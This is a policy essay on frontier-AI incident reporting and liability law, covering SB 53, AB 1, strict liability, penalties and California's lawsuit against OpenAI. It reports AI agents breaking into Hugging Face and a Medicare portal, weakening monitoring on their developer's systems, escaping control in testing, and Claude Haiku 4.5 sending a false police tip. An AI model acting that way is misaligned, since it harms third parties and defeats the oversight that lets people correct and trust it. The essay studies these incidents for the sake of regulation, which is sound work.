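The public learned about the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it and gave investigators access. But according to Mission Local, the investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

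If what OpenAI saw in May was serious enough to count as a near miss, then under a 72-hour rule the state would have learned of it weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company can say whether it was that serious, because the terms the investigators worked under did not let them find out.

In an update on 30 September, OpenAI said it had sent notices to 100 outside organizations that its models might have affected, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI for more information and, in November, sued the company over the break-in. A subpoena can obtain far more information than the short statement SB 53 requires, but Bonta knew to send one only because OpenAI had announced the attack.

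Employees may also find it risky to tell outsiders more than their company wants. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees who had allegedly shared confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

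### Two incidents that took months to report

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

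The following month, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it apparently misled nobody. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

None of the state laws would have required a report of either event, since neither hurt anyone or involved a known deception of the developer. The delays also show the limits of a deadline that starts at discovery. If Anthropic needed most of those two months to notice the tip, a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the delay very little, and only better monitoring would have helped. If a company instead finds a problem in June and spends the summer deciding whom to tell, a deadline could save months. OpenAI would have to disclose when its staff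 first knew of the Medicare breach before anyone could say whether slow detection or slow reporting caused that delay.

A law could deal with slow detection by counting the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident. Otherwise, a company that rarely checks its agents' activity has an advantage over one that checks every day, because it has fewer deadlines to meet.

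In both cases, the victims also needed to know more urgently than a California agency did. A police department can't discard a false tip without knowing which one is false, and a government needs to know that someone has entered its portal before it can secure it. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify organizations its model has harmed. General data breach laws sometimes do, but they usually depend on what personal information was exposed, and a false tip doesn't expose any.

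### Attempts to widen California's law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed the year before. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation as well as after release. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

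Extending SB 53 to models still in training would fill a gap. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through a training run of that size may not yet count. If it broke out of its test environment at that stage, the escape might not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

However, OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident. Constantin reports that the model's conduct would have to be capable of getting past a third party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information. This would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, and also some near misses, because the conduct only has to be capable of such a result. It would not cover the agents that weakened monitoring on OpenAI's own systems, because they did not affect a third party, or the false tip in Philadelphia,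 because it involved no confidential information.

OpenAI used a broader test when it decided whom to notify in September. Its 100 notices covered cases where a model got past security controls, might have made an online service unavailable, or had otherwise harmed someone else's website. California would learn of more incidents under a law based on those criteria than under the law OpenAI proposed, and the company has already shown that it can apply the criteria.

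Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported another explanation for the request: costly rules could protect OpenAI's lead. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, pointed out that smaller competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. This objection is reasonable for compulsory monitoring and security, which are expensive, but weak for incident reports, because a company that has already investigated a break-in can describe it with little extra work.

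In late October, legislators held another hearing on how SB 53 had worked. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promising a package of bills as soon as the next session began. She introduced the session's first bill, AB 1, on 7 December. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the previous summer's loss-of-control cases. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

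AB 1 would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. This could matter more than the shorter deadline, because an agency that receives a two-sentence report can now do little except read it and pass it on.

In *RTFB*, a reading of AB 1's text published the day after its introduction, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed the bill, assuming lawmakers would fix its technical problems. He thought it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. AB 1 still needs approval from both chambers and a new governor, and lawmakers could narrow it, as they did SB 53 in its last weeks.

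### How low to set the threshold

A low threshold gives officials a chance to act before a disaster and produces information much faster. If the state waits for deaths, it may go years without a report and then receive one far too late to be useful. OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the Hugging Face incident in May, which suggests that serious accidents with AI agents have early signs. The stated purpose of SB 53 was to generate evidence for later laws, and its definition did not serve that purpose well because it excluded the most important AI incident of the law's first year.

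The main objection is that a small office could receive more trivial reports than it can handle. Emergency staff who read 50 accounts of harmless glitches each morning may miss a report of a serious incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort information about incidents. They also conclude that the state must receive enough information about the serious ones.

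The number of reports would depend on the rule's wording. The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies large enough for SB 53's full duties. If each had as many cases in a year as OpenAI had notices, the office would receive 500 reports a year, or about two every working day. Two analysts could handle them if each report took a full day. If the rule covered every agent that ignored an instruction, the attack on Hugging Face alone could have led to 700 reports, one for each agent that joined it, unless the law treated the attack as a single incident. The EU's code allows signatories to combine similar incidents in one report.

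A low threshold might also make companies less candid. Because a report can amount to an admission of fault, a company that expects a lawsuit will let its lawyers write it. The company might also search less thoroughly for problems, since it cannot report what it has not found. American aviation has dealt with this by keeping the collection of safety reports separate from punishment. Pilots and others can report their own mistakes and near misses to a confidential program run by NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives its penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The program receives tens of thousands of reports a year.

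California already keeps incident reports confidential, but reporting does not protect a developer from penalties. The state could adopt part of the aviation approach by promising not to penalize a developer for a near miss that it reported promptly and honestly. The promise should not extend to actual harm, because a company could then escape responsibility for a break-in by reporting it. The American aviation record is encouraging, but it does not prove that the method would work for AI. Pilots are individuals with little to gain from hiding a mistake, while an AI developer may stand to lose billions of dollars if its reputation suffers.

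The best available design combines urgent reports with quarterly ones. A developer should have to report within about three days whenever its model breaks into someone else's system, someone steals the model's weights, or a model defeats the company's own controls outside a test of that behavior, even if no one has been hurt. It could report less serious near misses in a quarterly batch, under standard headings like those CSET proposed. Officials could then read the few urgent cases immediately and study the larger number of near misses for patterns.

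Any reporting threshold still depends on companies admitting that they have met it. ARI complained in 2025 that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on media reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. At the hearing on 10 August, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. AB 1 would place evaluators chosen by the state inside the largest developers, where they could notice incidents that the companies had not reported.

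## Liability for harm and penalties for breaking the rules

Incident reports can help a government limit harm, but people injured by a model receive compensation only if someone is liable to them. A civil penalty goes to the state and punishes a broken rule, such as a missed reporting deadline, whether or not anyone was hurt. A developer that files every report on time may still owe millions to an injured family.

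The 2023 order created neither liability nor penalties for AI developers. It ended with the usual clause stating that it created no rights enforceable in court. A company that willfully refused to answer the government's questions could have faced a fine of up to $10,000 under the Defense Production Act. Negligence and product liability law stayed in place, since a president cannot rewrite it, but no court had yet applied it to a catastrophe involving a frontier model.

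### What a victim must prove

Suppose a criminal persuades a chatbot to write code for an attack on a hospital's computers. The attack closes the hospital for a week and costs it $20 million, and a patient dies because the ambulance has to drive to another city. The police never find the criminal, so the patient's family and the hospital sue the model's developer for negligence. They must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage the law recognizes.

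California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists this rule among the laws that predate the bill. But courts hesitate to hold one party liable for another's crime, and the developer would argue that it owed no duty to strangers who had never used its product. The hospital also faces the problem that negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The hospital would have a stronger claim if it could show that the attack had damaged its equipment.

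To prove a breach, the family must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Frontier models have no settled standard of care, so each side would call experts to compare the company with its rivals. The newer laws help the family a little. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, so the family could tell a jury if the company had skipped a test it had promised to run. The law's findings, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, also state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The family's lawyer could quote that finding, although it does not create a legal duty.

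Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The family must show that the patient would have lived if the developer had been more careful, and the developer would reply that the criminal could have used another company's model, or a free one. Even if the family proves this, a stranger's deliberate crime can break the legal link between the carelessness and the death unless the developer could have foreseen it. A company that has tested its model's hacking ability and published warnings about it will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such a crime. That gives a company worried about liability another reason to test less, although a jury could treat the lack of testing as careless in itself.

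If a patient dies, the family can easily prove damage. After a near miss, there may be nothing to claim, because negligence law compensates people for losses, not for having been in danger. After a catastrophe, the losses could exceed everything the developer owns.

Claimants can also sue under product liability law, which in most American states makes the maker of a defective product liable even if it was careful. They must still prove the defect, often by showing that a safer design was feasible. This is difficult with a language model because, according to an article in the National Law Review, nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming.

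Claims about how a company runs its service may be easier to prove than claims about the model itself. In a case described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that OpenAI called her warning about a user "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. A jury can judge that alleged failure without understanding model weights. California's AB 316, which the law firm Metaverse Law lists among the state's AI safety laws, also prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

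### The lawsuits already in court

Courts are starting to consider some of these liability questions. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* reported more than 20 individual lawsuits against OpenAI. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve product liability cases, according to the National Law Review. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing.

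Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, which calls the product liability claims the most consequential. If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, Florida may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The state is seeking damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported.

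Social media companies have long defended themselves with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. AI companies will find this defense harder to use because a chatbot writes its own text. The defense has also weakened for social media companies. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes two recent verdicts against Meta in which juries considered whether the company's design choices had made harm foreseeable, rather than whether it was responsible for individual posts.

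Most of these cases concern conversations that harmed the user or someone the user knew. They may settle whether a chatbot is a product, but they will give less guidance on the hospital's case, where the victims never used the model and the criminal is unknown.

### Four ways to assign the cost

A legislature could leave negligence law unchanged. Developers would then pay damages only for harm caused by their carelessness, and courts would decide case by case what counts as careless. This keeps the rule flexible, but the first judgments could take years, and a developer that took every known precaution would pay nothing even if its model killed thousands of people.

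Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused, no matter how careful it had been. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Claimants would no longer have to prove that the developer breached a duty of care, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

Compulsory insurance is a way to cover damages that a developer could not afford to pay. The United States has required it of nuclear plants since 1957. Each plant buys about $500 million of private cover, and all the plants share the cost of a larger disaster, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Federal law caps the industry's liability at about that level, so the public bears the remaining risk unless Congress decides otherwise.

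Legislators could instead protect developers from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. This gives companies a strong reason to meet the standard, but its effect on safety depends on how good the standard is. If following one's own safety framework were enough, the hypothetical developer Birch would be as safe from lawsuits as Alder, despite having promised far less. Congress set up a fairer arrangement for childhood vaccines in 1986. It limited lawsuits against manufacturers but also created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without proof of fault.

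### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the most detailed argument for heavier liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He points out that developers keep the profits from a risky model while strangers bear much of the risk. Negligence law does not correct this, because a court would ask whether the developer neglected a particular precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still expose the public to great danger. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for better precautions and to consider whether to release the model at all. Weil thinks courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by treating the training and release of some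 advanced models as abnormally dangerous.

But the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a developer from risking a disaster so large that it could never pay for the damage. Weil would make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would set punitive damages high enough to reflect the larger risk. Courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in such cases. He would also require insurance against the harms a model might cause.

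Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which makes the expected damage $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion could pay for only a tenth of the disaster, so it has reason to worry about $100 million of the expected damage and ignore the other $900 million. Now suppose the model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, with $10 million in damage. To make the developer account for the ignored $900 million, a court would have to award $9 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident.

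A punitive award of $9 billion would be 900 times the actual damage. In 2003, the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If courts applied that limit, the award would have to be less than $100 million, about 1 percent of the calculated amount. Weil can partly answer this objection with a 1993 decision, in which the Supreme Court also considered how much harm the defendant's conduct might have caused. Even so, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and changing the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would cut the award from $9 billion to $900 million.

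The approach also works only if small accidents come before large ones. It suits a model that breaks into a few companies before it is able to shut down a power grid. It would do nothing about a model that behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, or about a pathogen whose first release was the disaster.

#### Slower innovation and missing insurance

Critics of strict liability argue that it would discourage useful models as well as dangerous ones. A developer whose model helps to cure a disease receives only a small part of the benefit, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold a model that would do far more good than harm. The problem is worst for models with published weights, as Narayanan and colleagues warned in 2023. A supporter of Weil could answer that governments can reward useful research directly, without making accident victims subsidize it.

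Insurance is also a practical difficulty, because insurers set prices from records of past losses and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. If a law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban frontier models. One could reply that when no insurer will cover a risk, the public is already bearing it without compensation. But insurers also refuse risks that are merely hard to measure, so their refusal doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

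Strict liability is easiest to defend when it is narrow. The rule could cover only deaths, injuries and physical damage suffered by people who never chose to use the model, because they had no chance to accept or avoid the risk. Ordinary law would still govern disputes over bad legal advice or faulty code. The legislature could cap liability at first, as Congress did for nuclear power, and raise the cap as insurers gained experience.

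### How large the penalties are

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have given the state its strongest power over developers. It would have required them to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against critical harm, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. The quality of a company's safety plan would have counted as evidence of whether it had taken that care, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, so a developer like Birch could not have protected itself by promising little. The attorney general could have sought damages for the actual harm, plus a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. These penalties would have applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm or serious property damage, according to the National Law Review.

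The amounts in the later state laws are much smaller:

| Law | Maximum penalty for a frontier developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | Vetoed September 2024 |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Replaced before it took effect |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force |
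| New York, RAISE Act as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won, about $20,000 | No fines before January 2027 at the earliest |

In Illinois, too, it is the attorney general who enforces the frontier law.

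Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $200 million in computing power could have brought a penalty of $20 million. SB 53's penalty section, which appears in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), covers large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a false statement about catastrophic risk, fail to report an incident or break their own frameworks. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Lawmakers lowered that maximum from $10 million in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

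OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.01 percent of that, or about 13 minutes of revenue. If running a promised test delayed a release by one day, and the delay cost the company just 1 percent of that day's revenue, it would lose about $1.1 million, slightly more than the largest fine for skipping the test. Fines add up across violations, but a developer that missed all four of its quarterly summaries on internal use would still owe at most $4 million. A company may fear bad publicity and a long investigation more than the fine.

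The EU could fine a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue up to $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The EU limit is a percentage of revenue, so it rises as the company grows, while SB 53's limit stays at $1 million unless the legislature changes it.

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so the group could not take OpenAI to court itself.

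SB 53 doesn't give victims a new right to sue either. Only whistleblowers gain one, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a "private right of action". They can win only court orders and their lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal publication. An engineer who lost a job for reporting a danger might therefore get it back under SB 53, but would have to seek compensation under other laws. The law might provide useful evidence to the family of a patient who died in an attack, but nothing else.

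### Europe's new product law and the directive it withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, one of two liability laws the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped people prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it that October.

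The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive. Countries must write it into their national laws by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. A court can presume a defect, its causal role, or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and that the case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

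This would be a real improvement for the patient's family. They would still need to show that the model was probably defective, for example because its safeguards were weaker than the public could reasonably expect. But the developer could not reduce what it owed by pointing out that a criminal had also contributed to the death. The hospital would get nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes.

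The directive also does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In most countries, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and developers of poorly understood models may well try this defense. A developer is not liable for a product that it never put on the market or into service, so the directive would probably not cover an accident during internal testing. Models that reached the market before 9 December remain under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them.

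### American bills to widen or narrow liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court. Claimants could sue over careless design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. States could keep stronger protections. The bill would settle the question that the Florida case raises, but causation would still be hard to prove when a stranger misuses a model. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse with the current Congress in early January.

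A 2025 Rhode Island bill was closer to Weil's approach. It would have made developers strictly liable when a model injured someone who was not using it, if the same conduct by a human would have been grounds for a lawsuit. The bill did not pass that year.

Other bills would have limited developers' liability. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered a defense against injury lawsuits to developers that obtained a safety certificate from a private body licensed by the state. The legislature did not enact it that year. In Illinois, SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for the largest disasters if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in 2026, but the legislature instead passed SB 315, with its audits. Under SB 3444, a merely careless developer could have been liable for a small accident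 but not for a catastrophe, which is the opposite of what Weil recommends.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled its customers and the public about both. It calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with known flaws. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks and, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

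The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was also accused of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding details of these incidents.

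The complaint's title cites two older, broader laws rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law prohibits serious interference with rights the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported that the state also wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not list them.

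The penalty per violation is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. Two defendants would owe at most $400,000 if the judge counted 80 losses of control, but could owe up to $5 billion if the judge counted a million customers misled by a false promise. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

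In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and continued to cooperate with Bonta's office. Pointing to other developers is a weak defense, because a whole industry can be careless, but it could help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably prevent such incidents. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on anything by early December.

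#### What a ruling would settle

Of the state's two claims, only the deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people about its safeguards. If the state wins on that claim alone, existing law will punish broken promises about safety, but a developer that had promised nothing could run the same tests without risking a similar suit.

A win on public nuisance would matter more, because it would mean that careless testing can be unlawful even when nobody is injured and no AI law sets a standard. The outcome is hard to predict. California's courts have applied nuisance law broadly, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law that broadly to an opioid maker. OpenAI could also argue that it has already fixed the problem, so the court has nothing to stop.

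SB 53 probably would not shield the company from a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The company might argue that the legislature chose specific rules for frontier developers in SB 53, and that state officials had decided the break-in did not fall under its reporting rule. But California's Supreme Court held in 1999 that a business can escape the Unfair Competition Law only if another law actually permits its conduct or bars the lawsuit, and SB 53 does not permit careless testing.

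If Bonta wins, a judge will have to decide what safe testing requires, including details such as network isolation and human monitoring. A similar concern arose in 2025, when the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI and asked for an order that included mandatory age checks. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* called that case well reasoned but said the requested order "amounts to public policy". A judge hears only the parties' evidence, and the order would bind only OpenAI. A settlement might produce useful safeguards at one company but leave the legal questions open for its rivals.

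Relying on general laws has one political advantage, because the White House's preemption proposal of March 2026 would spare ordinary state laws on fraud and consumer protection. A federal law based on that proposal could override SB 53 and still allow the deception claim.

Most of the money will not go to Hugging Face, whatever the judge decides, and the company would have to bring its own case. The federal law against computer hacking allows victims to sue, but only over intentional access, and OpenAI would deny that anyone at the company intended the break-in. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but it does not establish intent. Hugging Face would therefore probably rely on negligence, and would have to show what the attack had cost it.
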